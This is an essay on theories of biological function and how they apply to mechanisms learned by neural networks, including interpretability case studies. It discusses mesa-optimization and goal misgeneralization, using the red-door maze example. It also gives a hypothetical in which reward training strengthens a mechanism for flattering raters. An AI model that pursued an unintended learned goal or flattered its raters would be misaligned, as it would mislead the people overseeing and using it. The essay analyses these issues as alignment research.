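# Can gradient-based training give models functions and goals nobody intended?

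## Functions, goals and how networks are trained

In the philosophy of biology, the function of a part is what the part is for, not everything it does. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, and hardly anyone doubts that pumping is its function and the sound is a side effect. Yet nobody designed the heart, and philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about what makes one effect a function and another a side effect.

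Artificial neural networks raise similar questions. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose a measure of success, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well by that measure. The finished network, or model, sometimes contains a learned mechanism, which is a set of weights and activations that does a recognizable job even though no engineer planned it. Does such a mechanism have a function, and could that function be one the network's designers never wanted? Could the whole model have a goal of its own?

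*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a toy case. Engineers train a model to find its way through mazes and reward it for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes is red. Once the model scores well, the engineers move it to mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. The model may head for the blue door. It may instead head for the red objects, just as skillfully, in which case it did well in training for a reason the engineers did not intend. Suppose it does head for the red objects, and someone finds a mechanism inside it that responds to red and turns the model toward it. That mechanism could be described either as a door-finder that malfunctions when the doors are blue or as a red-finder that works correctly.

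### What it means to be for something

The claim that the heart is for pumping means more than that hearts pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists three standard requirements for any account of function: it should explain something, distinguish functions from accidental usefulness, and allow for malfunction.

On many accounts, a part's function must explain why the part exists. The philosopher Garson points out in *Function and Teleology* that this seems paradoxical, because a kidney must already exist before it can filter blood. The Darwinian reply is that what earlier organs did explains why later ones exist. Ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and have offspring, so there are hearts today. The thumping of those hearts contributed nothing to this. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025)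 gives this reply, then objects that my heart is for pumping my blood, not my ancestors'. The objection is weaker if functions belong to kinds, since hearts as a kind pump the blood of whoever has them. But it does show that a history of how hearts came to exist needs a further step before it provides a standard for a particular heart now.

A useful effect is not necessarily a function. Noses hold up glasses, but nobody thinks that is their function. The sound of a heartbeat is useful to a doctor with a stethoscope, but it is still a side effect.

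A part can have a function that it fails to perform, or even one that it cannot perform. In an example from Nanay's *A Modal Theory of Function*, a heart that skips a beat malfunctions at that moment but still has the function of pumping. Philosophers call function claims "normative" for this reason, but most of them use the word in a weak sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, those who build theories of meaning on functions take the norms to be descriptive, so nothing follows about what anyone ought to do or want. Similarly, if a mechanism in a network had a harmful function, it could work exactly as it should, in this weak sense, while doing harm.

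Robert Cummins, whose 1975 paper is the source of the causal-role account, rejects the last of the three demands. On his view, a heart that has a hole in its wall and no longer moves enough blood lacks the function of doing so.

### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

Much of the modern debate descends from Larry Wright's 1973 article "Functions". Wright held that the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

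(a) X is there because it does Z;
(b) Z results from X's being there.

Godfrey-Smith (1993) recalls in *Functions* that definitions of function before Wright's ran to six lines or more. They were meant to make it possible to deduce the existence of hearts from the need for circulating blood, but no amount of revision made the deduction work. Wright required only that pumping help explain why hearts are there, and that thumping not help explain it. He also meant his definition to cover artifacts such as wipers, which are on the windshield because they clear off water.

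The formula covers too much. Christopher Boorse replied in 1976 with a set of counterexamples. *Against Organizational Functions* (Garson, 2017) retells the best known, in which a hose in a laboratory springs a leak and gives off a noxious gas. The gas knocks out every scientist who comes to seal the leak, so the leak stays. The leak is there because it knocks out scientists, and it knocks them out because it is there. Both of the formula's conditions hold, but knocking out scientists is not the leak's function.

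There are many similar cases. Obesity makes people sedentary, which keeps them obese. A small rock in a fast stream holds up a large one, and the current would carry the small rock away if it didn't. Wright later conceded the case of a man who grips an electrified pole and can't let go, because the current passing through his grip locks his muscles. Even the sound of a heartbeat can qualify. If a doctor hears something wrong in it and saves the patient, the sound is part of the reason the heart is still there.

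Condition (b) also has a problem. A heart that cannot pump does not cause pumping, so the formula, read literally, implies that pumping is not a function it is failing to perform. Many later writers in Wright's tradition drop (b) and tighten (a). Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan, working independently in the 1980s, required that the part result from a process of selection. Wright later required that the effect be a "virtue".

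Any account of function applied to neural networks has to handle the example of the hose. A learned mechanism may well persist through training because of what it does, but so does the leak in the hose. The account has to show that the mechanism shares with the heart whatever feature the leak lacks.

### Functions without goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, treats having a function and having a goal as two different ways a thing can be subject to standards. A heart does not pursue anything, but its activity can go better or worse by the standard of its function. This does not make the heart an agent. Glaciers also act on their surroundings, but they are subject to neither kind of standard.

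Hubinger and colleagues draw a related distinction between what a system is optimized for and what it optimizes for. People have optimized the bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, but the cap doesn't optimize for anything. A trained network could be like the cap, or it could be what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, a model that searches among options and evaluates them against an objective represented inside it. So the red-seeking mechanism in the maze might have a function even if the model had no goal, and evidence for the function would not by itself be evidence for a goal.

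### How training changes a network

A network begins with random weights. The training program runs it on some examples, compares its outputs with what the examples call for, and condenses the discrepancy into a single number, the loss. Then it changes the weights slightly, in the direction that most reduces the loss, and repeats the procedure many times over. This is gradient descent, and its rule fits on one line:

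new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

Gradient descent updates the weights *w* by the rule *w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*). The gradient ∇*L* gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss *L* would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. The learning rate η is a small positive number that scales the step. Gerstner (2019), in *Artificial Neural Networks*, distinguishes a batch rule, which updates the weights once after going through all the examples, from an online or stochastic rule, which updates them after each example. Most large networks use a method between these two, updating the weights after each small random batch of examples.

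A minimal network might have a single weight *w* that multiplies its input. Suppose the input is 2, the correct output is 6, and the loss is the squared error. With *w* = 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss at that point is −16, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight by 1.6, to 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the loss has fallen to 0.64.

The training program calculates each change to the weights only from the slope of the loss. It makes changes that lower the loss, regardless of why they do so. It repeatedly revises one network rather than selecting the best of many competing networks. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) nonetheless counts this process as selection acting on the weights, and notes that a biologist could flip the sign of the loss and call it fitness. Whether this is selection in the sense that gives hearts their function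 is disputed.

The source of the loss depends on the kind of training. In supervised learning, each example comes with a correct answer. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. The network assigns a probability to every category, the program supplies the right label, and gradient descent shifts the weights to make that label more probable. The classifier's answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

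Language models first learn to predict the next word in a text, so the text itself supplies the labels. The model reads a passage and spreads probability over all the words (strictly, fragments of words) that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that does come next. If that probability was one half, the loss is about 0.7, and if it was one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. Truth and helpfulness affect the loss only so far as they help to predict what people wrote.

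Reinforcement learning provides no correct answer at all. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and finds itself in a new situation that depends partly on what it just did. A move that earns nothing now may be the only route to a large reward later, and so the training method has to pass credit backward. Butlin describes how a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari games did this. It kept an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and after each move it corrected the estimate in the direction of

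*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state, *a*′ is the best action available there, and γ discounts later rewards. If the new state looks more promising than the old estimate implied, the estimate for the move that led there goes up, and over many games the estimates for all the earlier moves in the chain go up too. Butlin thinks this sensitivity to later consequences is why reinforcement learning produces agents with goals and the training of AlexNet does not.

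Developers of current language models commonly train them first on next-word prediction and then with reinforcement learning, where rewards may reflect human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Such a model is therefore trained on a sequence of objectives, and a mechanism that formed under one of them may persist under the next.

### Intent, training objective and learned objective

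People who say that a model "was trained to" do something may mean any of three things. The designers' intent is what the people who build the model want it to do. The training objective is the loss or reward that training actually optimizes. The learned objective is whatever the trained model itself pursues, if it pursues anything. Hubinger and colleagues, who drew this distinction, call the training objective the base objective and the learned objective the mesa-objective, a term they reserve for models that carry out a search of their own.

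The training objective can differ from what the engineers intended. Suppose they wanted a model to leave a maze and rewarded it for reaching a door, because doors lead out. A model that stops on the threshold earns full reward without leaving the maze. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of eliminating this difference the outer alignment problem.

The other gap, between the training objective and the learned objective, is their inner alignment problem. In the red door example, the reward was 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Rewarding the model for reaching something red would have given the same result in every training maze, so the rewards could not determine which objective the model learned. If it learned to reach red things, something else must have made the difference, perhaps the starting weights or the fact that color is easier to detect than shape. When a model competently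 pursues the wrong objective in new situations, researchers call it goal misgeneralization. The training objective cannot correct this after training stops, because the model's outputs then depend on its weights and inputs and no longer on the reward.

Either gap can occur without the other, and the two can also cancel out. For example, a model trained on the faulty door reward might happen to learn to leave the maze. It would then miss the training objective but do what its designers wanted.

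None of this yet settles what the red-responding mechanism is for. The engineers wanted the model to find doors, the reward went up when it reached doors, and the mechanism responds to red. Which of these facts, if any, fixes the mechanism's function depends on the account of function one accepts. On the selected-effects, or etiological, account, a part's function is the past effect for which selection favored parts of its kind. On the causal-role account, it is what the part contributes to a capacity of the system containing it, however the part got there. On another view, which suits tools and machines, an artifact's functions come from the intentions of the people who make or use it. Other accounts define function by what the system is now. On the best known of these, the organizational account, a part's function is what it does to maintain a system that in turn maintains the part.

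## The view that functions come from a history of selection

Millikan and Neander made a history of selection part of the definition of function. Hearts have such a history. Some ancestral animals had hearts that pumped better than others, and they left more offspring, so the better hearts spread. On Neander's 1991 version, an item's function is to do what earlier items of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors reproduce and so led natural selection to favor the genes behind it. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, explains why this definition avoids Boorse's counterexamples. The leak in the laboratory hose persists because of what it does, and obesity may perpetuate itself, but neither has outcompeted a rival by doing so.

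### How stripes came to be for deterring flies

Tsetse flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, and the leading explanation of zebra stripes, which Garson uses as an example, is that they deter biting flies. The explanation depends on a series of past events. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, compared the best-known definitions of selected effects and extracted a standard version. For zebras, it has four conditions:

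1. In some ancestral population, some zebras had stripes and others did not.
2. Stripes made fly bites less likely.
3. Because of this, some striped zebras left more offspring than they would have left without stripes.
4. This advantage has influenced how common stripes are among zebras now.

If all four hold, deterring flies is a function of the stripes. To see how the last condition follows from the others, suppose that zebras reproduce by cloning and that a striped zebra leaves 1.1 offspring for every one a plain zebra leaves. If 1 percent of zebras have stripes at the start, about half have them after 48 generations and more than 99 percent after 100. A living zebra has stripes partly because its ancestors' stripes deterred flies, not because its own do.

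Stripes also entertain people on safari. That never helped a zebra reproduce, so it is a side effect.

Rama (2025) notes in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism* that the explanation is about why stripes persist, not how they first arose. A mutation may have produced the first striped zebra by chance. A trait also doesn't have to spread through the whole population to have a function. About 1 percent of male ruffs, which are wading birds, look like females, and Garson argues that these males' unusual features have functions even though selection keeps them rare.

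Selection can favor a trait for different effects at different times. Ostriches inherited their wings from ancestors that flew, and if any past selection counted, the wings would still be for flying. Godfrey-Smith's 1994 "modern history" version of the view avoids this result by defining a trait's functions as the effects that explain why selection has maintained it recently. Ostriches now use their wings for balance and display, so if selection has maintained the wings for those uses, they are the wings' functions. Paul Griffiths, another philosopher of biology, proposed that the period counted as recent should be long enough for a useless trait to have begun to degenerate.

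### Parts that cannot do what they are for

Millikan looks to history mainly because things with functions can fail. In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan (1989) asks what puts a defective can opener in the same category as working ones. It can't be what the thing does, because it opens no cans. It can't be resemblance, because driftwood may look just like an oar without being one, and a can opener that uses a wholly new principle may look like no earlier can opener and still be a can opener that doesn't work. Nor can it be that typical members of the category succeed, since the typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate.

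Defining a part's function by its present dispositions, as whatever it would do under normal conditions, still requires history to settle which conditions are normal. A mouse will run from a cat, but not if the mouse is under water, and being under water is normal for a shark. If "normal" meant average, moving all the other mice into outer space would change what was normal for the one left behind. Millikan concludes that the normal conditions for a mouse must be something like those in which earlier mice's dispositions helped them survive.

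Explaining functions by a history of selection makes malfunction easy to describe. A heart is for pumping blood because of its history, so a diseased heart still has that function even if its present structure leaves it unable to pump. Something can also fail to perform its function without being defective. Most sperm, for example, never fertilize an egg because they never meet one.

One objection to this view is that if a zebra came together by chance from loose molecules, its stripes would have no function. Millikan accepts this consequence. A more ordinary objection is that William Harvey worked out what the heart does in the seventeenth century, two hundred years before Darwin, so he can't have meant anything about natural selection. Millikan replies that she is not describing what people have in mind when they talk about functions. Her definition is meant to be like the chemist's definition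 of water as H₂O, which identifies what water is even if people who use the word know no chemistry. Whether her definition succeeds depends on whether the things that people ordinarily say are for something have a history of selection behind them. By the same standard, whether a piece of a network has a function would not depend on how willing we are to say that it is "for" something.

### From genes to learning

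Natural selection is too slow to account for many apparent functions. A region of the human brain helps people recognize written words, but writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a region for reading it. Millikan had already allowed in 1984, however, that learning can create functions. Suppose a rat in a cage tries various actions and finds that pressing a lever brings food. It then presses the lever more often and does the other things less. The rat now presses the lever because earlier presses brought food, much as stripes exist because of an effect that earlier stripes had. On this view, the function of the lever-pressing is to produce food.

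However, Millikan's definition applies to things that arise as copies of earlier things. She thinks one press of the lever counts as a copy of another. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, finds it more natural to say that the rat already had several dispositions and kept one of them. Synapses, the connections between neurons, are even harder to describe as copies. Some survive and others disappear, but the survivors produce no copies of themselves.

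Garson's evidence that synapses compete comes from experiments on kittens in the 1960s. Most neurons in the relevant part of a kitten's visual cortex normally respond to both eyes. If an experimenter covers one eye from birth, then within a few months most of these neurons respond only to the other eye, even after the cover comes off. Disuse alone can't explain this, because when both eyes are covered, the neurons still respond to both. The active synapses from the open eye must somehow drive out those from the covered one.

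Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, describe a simpler, imaginary case. A rat enters a new environment that contains edible red things and inedible blue things. One neuron tends to fire at red things and another at blue things, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. Only eating the red things brings a reward, so the rat's brain keeps the first connection and eliminates the second. Although no gene changed and the surviving connection did not reproduce, Garson and Papineau hold that it has acquired a new function, which is to cause feeding.

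Garson's generalized version of the account covers all these cases. On this version, a trait's functions are the activities that caused its differential reproduction or differential retention in a population. Differential retention means that one thing lasts longer or more securely than its alternatives. The words "in a population" exclude cases like hard rocks outlasting soft ones on a beach.

Garson defends the definition with a parity argument. He says the reason to accept the selected-effects account of stripes and hearts is that it distinguishes functions from accidents, explains why a trait is there, and allows for malfunction. Differential retention does all three for the kitten's synapses. The surviving synapses are there because they carried information from the open eye, their other effects are accidents, and they could later malfunction by no longer carrying that information. So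 anyone who accepts the original account for those reasons should accept the broader one too, unless there is an independent reason to require copying.

Garson says explicitly that the argument doesn't depend on how closely learning resembles evolution. Differences between training and natural selection would therefore count against a similar argument about neural networks only if they mattered to one of the three jobs. But the argument should persuade only people who accept the original account because it does those jobs. Garson concedes that someone who accepts it because biologists use "function" to mean "what natural selection favored" has no such reason to extend it.

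In his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea also grounds functions partly in selection. On his account, an outcome is a system's function only if the system produces it robustly, across a range of conditions, and some process has stabilized it because of its consequences. Natural selection can do this, and so can learning from feedback. If a child practices throwing a ball into a basket and keeps the movements that work, learning has stabilized those movements because they get the ball in. Shea's emphasis on feedback fits machine learning more closely than Millikan's emphasis on copying, since the loss and the reward provide feedback.

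### If training is a kind of selection

Suppose for now that training a neural network counts as selection in the relevant sense. A learned mechanism's function is then whatever effect caused training to keep it. The designers' wishes influence that function only by affecting what training keeps.

On this account, functions depend on what happened and not on what anyone values or intends, a feature Garson calls realism. Some selection involves minds, as when animals choose their mates, but the function of the resulting trait still depends on the history of those choices and not on anyone's present wishes. Suppose that people who rate a model's answers want honesty but tend to give higher ratings to flattery, and that training strengthens a mechanism because it flatters them. Flattering the raters would be the mechanism's function, although neither the designers nor the raters wanted it. If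 damage to the network later made the mechanism produce blunt criticism, it would be malfunctioning, even if people welcomed the criticism.

This norm is real in the same weak sense as the norm for hearts. It can conflict with what the designers wanted, and such conflicts have a precedent in biology. Garson suggests that the brain changes behind drug addiction may be dysfunctional by the standard of natural selection but functional by the standard of selection among synapses.

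In Millikan's own theory, a thing can get a function from what its ancestors did, or it can get a "derived" function from the function of whatever produced it. For example, evolution gave animals the ability to learn, and what they learn can derive a function from what that ability is for. Garson considers this extra step unnecessary for synapses, but it could change the conclusion about networks. The program that trained the maze model was a tool, and its function was arguably to get doors found by producing models that find them. If so, the red-responding mechanism has finding doors as a derived function, even if training kept it because it led the model to red things. Leading the model to red things would fulfill both functions in every training maze, but not in a maze with blue doors.

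Millikan's remarks about normal conditions also apply to the maze. If the mechanism is for finding doors, its normal conditions are presumably those of training, where the doors were red. Its failure to find a blue door would then be more like the failure of a sperm that never meets an egg than that of a diseased heart. The mechanism is intact, but the engineers have moved it to a place where the way it did its job no longer works.

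Training in stages raises the problem of the ostrich's wings again. A mechanism might form while a language model learns to predict text, then survive a later round of reinforcement learning because it does something else that earns reward. On Godfrey-Smith's version, the more recent effect is the mechanism's function. But if the later training only left the mechanism unchanged, it is harder to say whether the old function remains, because nothing has been maintaining the mechanism for any of its effects.

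### Are functions causes rather than effects?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, argue that the account reverses the order of function and selection. They call natural selection a passive filter that lets some traits through and blocks others but does no physical work. Organisms do that work. A heart has to pump, and the pumping has to benefit the animal, before selection can preserve it, so selection can at most preserve a function that already exists. They add that evolution has discarded many traits that worked well enough, such as the early kinds of eye that better eyes replaced. Those early eyes surely had functions even though they were replaced. Rama similarly concludes that there is "no selection without function".

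A defender can accept much of this. In the zebra explanation, the stripes already deterred flies before they spread, and they spread partly because of it. Deterring flies became their function only later, much as a person can be the founder of a dynasty only because of what happened after her death. The early eyes are not much of a problem either, since they too had spread by displacing something worse. Brand-new traits are a more serious problem. On this view, a mutation that helps its first bearer has a useful effect but no function until selection has acted on it, which García-Valdecasas and Deacon find unacceptable and Garson accepts.

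Part of the objection doesn't apply to networks, because gradient descent isn't a passive filter. It changes the weights directly instead of selecting among variants that arise independently. But García-Valdecasas and Deacon also think a function needs a beneficiary, and it isn't clear that a network benefits from having a low loss.

Critics also raise an objection that applies only to the loosest versions of the account. The heart's red color passes from parent to offspring as reliably as its pumping does, so if inheritance were enough to give a trait a function, being red would be a function of the heart. Stricter versions avoid this problem by requiring that selection favored the trait *for* the effect in question, and selection never favored hearts for being red. Neural networks require the same strictness, because training can leave a mechanism in place when it does no harm or comes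 along with something useful. Surviving training is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a mechanism has a function.

### Do selected effects explain anything?

Christie and colleagues dispute the claim that supporters usually put first, that a trait's function explains why the trait exists. They grant that it does in the simple zebra story, where the flies never change. But if flies can evolve to prefer whichever pattern is most common, stripes protect zebras only while stripes are rare, and would attract bites if they became common. Stripes still meet all four conditions for having a function, and that function is still to deter flies, but it leaves out the main reason stripes succeeded, which was their rarity.

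Their real-life example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Finches with red heads are aggressive and drive black-headed ones away from nest holes, but they lose time and energy fighting each other. Black-headed finches put more effort into raising their young. In the wild there is about one red-headed bird for every three black-headed ones. Biologists model such cases as a game between "hawks", which fight, and "doves", which give way. If *V* is the value of the nest hole, *C* the cost of a fight and *p* the proportion of hawks, the expected payoffs from an encounter are:

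hawk: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*
dove: (1 − *p*)*V*/2

When *C* is greater than *V*, each type does better while it is rare, and the payoffs are equal at *p* = *V*/*C*. If the harm from a fight is four times the value of the nest, a quarter of the birds will end up as hawks. On the selected-effects account, the function of the red-headed birds' aggression is to defeat rivals for nest holes. This function is sensible, but it doesn't explain why only a quarter of the birds are aggressive. Christie and colleagues conclude that the account presents one fragment of the evolutionary explanation as the whole.

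Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, replies that a function is only part of the explanation, even in the simple cases. A full explanation of gills would also include the genes involved and the alternatives available. No one could understand why aggressive finches exist without knowing that aggression wins nest holes, and in Okasha's view that is enough. For talk of functions to be objective, it must be possible to work out the function from the complete history, but it need not be possible to work out the history from the function.

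Others defend the account by disputing what it is meant to explain. Kingsbury (2023), in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*, argues that Christie and colleagues mistake the account's aims, since it concerns the functions of individuals' traits and not how common a trait is in a population. In *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* (2024), Shea replies that functions serve to pick out the outcomes that selection has systematically stabilized, and that they can do so even in complicated equilibria like the finches'.

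These replies save the account from refutation but weaken one of its attractions. Dewey, in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*, asks why selected effects alone should determine a trait's function if they are only one of several factors needed to explain the trait. Part of the answer may be that a function has to be something the trait does, and the other factors are not. In the story of the adapting flies, rarity helped stripes to spread, but it isn't something that stripes do. This explains why selected effects are candidates for being functions, but it doesn't show that having been selected is what makes them functions, and a supporter of a rival account would deny that it is.

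Okasha also thinks that cases in which a population never reaches a stable equilibrium are harder than the case of the finches. This could matter for networks, because how much a mechanism reduces the loss depends on what the rest of the network does, and training keeps changing that. A mechanism that was useful early on may become redundant, or useful for some other reason. Functions would be easiest to assign where training had settled and some steady effect explained why the mechanism stayed.

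Selection also varies in strength, whereas people usually suppose that a part either has a function or doesn't. The philosopher John Matthewson has argued that no biological fact settles how strong selection must be to give a part a function. Kingsbury proposes that any amount is enough. This implies a great many minor functions, and she admits that even the sound of the heart might be one if it ever helped an ancestor slightly. Gradient descent responds to every effect of a weight on the loss, however slight. If its adjustments count as selection, her proposal would imply even more functions in a large model, most of them too small for anyone to notice.

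## The view that functions are contributions to what a system does

To apply the selected-effects account to a mechanism inside a network, a researcher would have to find out why training kept the mechanism. Most people who study the insides of networks instead ask how the finished network's parts together produce some behavior. On the causal-role account, answering that question is enough to assign functions to the parts.

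### Cummins's definition

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, begins by rejecting the assumption, shared by nearly everyone in the debate, that a part's function explains why the part is there. He thinks this is true only of things people put somewhere on purpose. In one of his examples, a stone falls from a collapsing building, lodges in a mosaic, and happens to cast a shadow that shows the time. Local people have used it as a sundial for centuries. Telling the time is now the stone's function, but it doesn't explain why the stone is there.

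His biological example is the contractile vacuole, a pouch that single-celled organisms called protozoans use to expel excess water. Freshwater protozoans need one because water constantly seeps into them. Some marine protozoans also have one, although water tends to seep out of them. Cummins argues that both kinds have the vacuole because they inherited a genetic plan for it, and that the plan is the same whatever the vacuole does. A defender of selected effects could reply that this explains why an individual has a vacuole, but not why so many individuals have that plan. Cummins allows that functions can help explain the latter, but he doesn't think that is the purpose of attributing functions.

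On his view, functions explain how a system does something. An assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do some simpler task, and they do these tasks in a certain order. A worker may also whistle, but her function on the line is whatever we cite to explain how the line makes the product.

The definition generalizes this. Suppose *x* is a part of a system *s*, and *A* is an analysis that explains one of the system's capacities by breaking it down into simpler ones. Then the function of *x* in *s* is to do F, relative to *A*, when two conditions hold:

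1. *x* is capable of doing F in *s*;
2. *A* gives an appropriate and adequate explanation of the system's capacity, and does so partly by citing *x*'s capacity to do F.

Relative to the usual explanation of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste, the heart's function is to pump. We normally leave this explanation unstated because everyone assumes it. This definition of function does not refer to evolution. Cummins argues that if flying stopped helping pigeons survive, their wings would still have the function of enabling them to fly, because the wings would still explain how pigeons fly.

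This view doesn't depend on designers' intentions either. Cummins sets them aside in a footnote, partly because a thing's real function may differ from its intended one, as with social institutions and "complex computers".

### Anatomy without selection history

Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, point out that functional anatomists already assign functions in this way. An anatomist might study how a fish's jaw crushes things. If a muscle draws two bones together, and this helps explain the crushing, then drawing the bones together is the muscle's function. The anatomist may have chosen the jaw because the fish eats snails, but the snails play no part in the analysis. If the fish also made mating sounds with its jaw, the muscle would still have the same function in crushing.

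Anatomists have a practical reason to work this way, since selection history is very hard to recover. If selection favors lizards that can run for longer, their hearts may grow and they may lay more eggs, because the same genes affect several traits. A biologist who saw only the result would struggle to say which trait selection had favored. The history of insect wings is unclear even though it has been well studied. In 1985 Kingsolver and Koehl tested models of insects with very short wings and found that the wings didn't help with flight but did help the insect warm up. Selection may therefore have favored wings first for warmth and later for flight. Amundson and Lauder think it is virtually impossible to identify when the change happened.

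Engineers can save copies of a network throughout its training, which gives them a better record than fossils provide. But they still face a version of the lizard problem, because each step of gradient descent changes many weights at once.

### From anatomy to interpretability

The closest thing to functional anatomy in AI research is mechanistic interpretability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, likens it to the way biologists break a system into parts and work out what each part contributes. He adds that networks develop specialized roles that their designers frequently did not anticipate. (XAI is short for explainable AI.)

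A part doesn't get a function just by carrying information. Researchers can often train a second program, called a probe, to read some fact off a network's activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to intervene on the network, for example by ablation, which means disabling part of it to see how its behavior changes.

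### A network that adds by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get almost all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed and rather sudden improvement grokking.

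Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network did it. It turned each number into an angle and added the angles, a little like adding hours on a clock face. For a given frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The first layer supplies the sine and cosine of this angle, and does the same for *b*. Later layers combine them using a trigonometric identity:

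cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

They also use the matching identity for the sine. For each possible answer *c*, the network then computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). If *c* is the right answer, the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, its maximum.

A single frequency doesn't separate the right answer from the wrong ones very well, and this network used five, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. But at *k* = 35 the same answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer totals 5 and this wrong one totals about 1.4.

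Patterns in the weights and activations first suggested this explanation, and ablations supported it. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies, the network's performance fell to chance. When they removed the other 95 percent of frequencies, it improved slightly. On Cummins's definition, these results are enough to say that the first layer has the function of supplying sines and cosines, relative to this explanation of how the network adds. The first layer also represented a sixth frequency, but later parts of the network made no significant use of it. That frequency seems to have no function in the addition, although a probe could presumably detect it.

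The network also shows how a function depends on which capacity one analyzes. The weights that had memorized the training pairs remained for a while after the rotation mechanism had formed, until weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, removed them. Those weights had the function of storing answers relative to the network's capacity to answer the training pairs, but they had no function relative to its capacity to answer new pairs and probably interfered with it.

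Other researchers found networks that solve the same problem somewhat differently. Some, called "pizzas" to distinguish them from "clocks" like Nanda's, average the two positions on the circle instead of adding the angles. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both kinds carry out the same, more abstract procedure, which resembles identifying a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. In the networks, each group of neurons roughly narrows down the possible answers, and the right answer is the one consistent with all the groups.

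So one might describe a neuron's function as helping to add angles, or as narrowing down the answers. Cummins can accept both descriptions because he assigns functions only relative to an analysis.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

A full-sized language model is much harder to analyze. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a more interpretable model to stand in for parts of the original. This model's units, called features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as a word or a rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues traced which features influenced which others, then tested their findings by changing activations in Haiku itself.

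In one case, the researchers asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied a first line ending in "grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Because Haiku produces text one word at a time, it could have reached the end of that line before selecting a rhyme.

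When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku changed the middle of the line as well, so that it led up to "habit". They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", which affected the last word only if they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the added word 70 percent of the time. One poem, whose first line ended in "light", continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

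Relative to this explanation of how Haiku writes couplets, the features at the line break have the function of determining which word the next line will end on. Other features make that word rhyme by responding to the sound of the first line and activating words that match. That is why the researchers could make the second line end in "green" when the first ended in "light", even though the two words don't rhyme.

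Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated, and their tracing method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their experiments show that this mechanism exists, but not that Haiku always writes rhymes this way.

Other models may work differently. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It used steering, which means adding activations that push the model toward a different outcome. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested three families of models and got more mixed results. They could detect the coming rhyme with a probe at the line break in all three, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when they replaced activations to see what depended on them, only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information.

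Part of the difference may come from the methods. Steering shows that a model responds to certain activations when someone puts them there, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on them without that intervention. On Cummins's definition, the activations have the function of setting up the rhyme only if they help explain how the model rhymes when it isn't being steered.

### Clouds and tumors

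Critics object that almost anything can have a function on this definition. Amundson and Lauder collect some of their examples. Clouds would have the function of making rain in the water cycle, and the heart would have the function of contributing to an animal's weight. Even the heart's thumping would have a function if we were explaining the noise the circulatory system makes.

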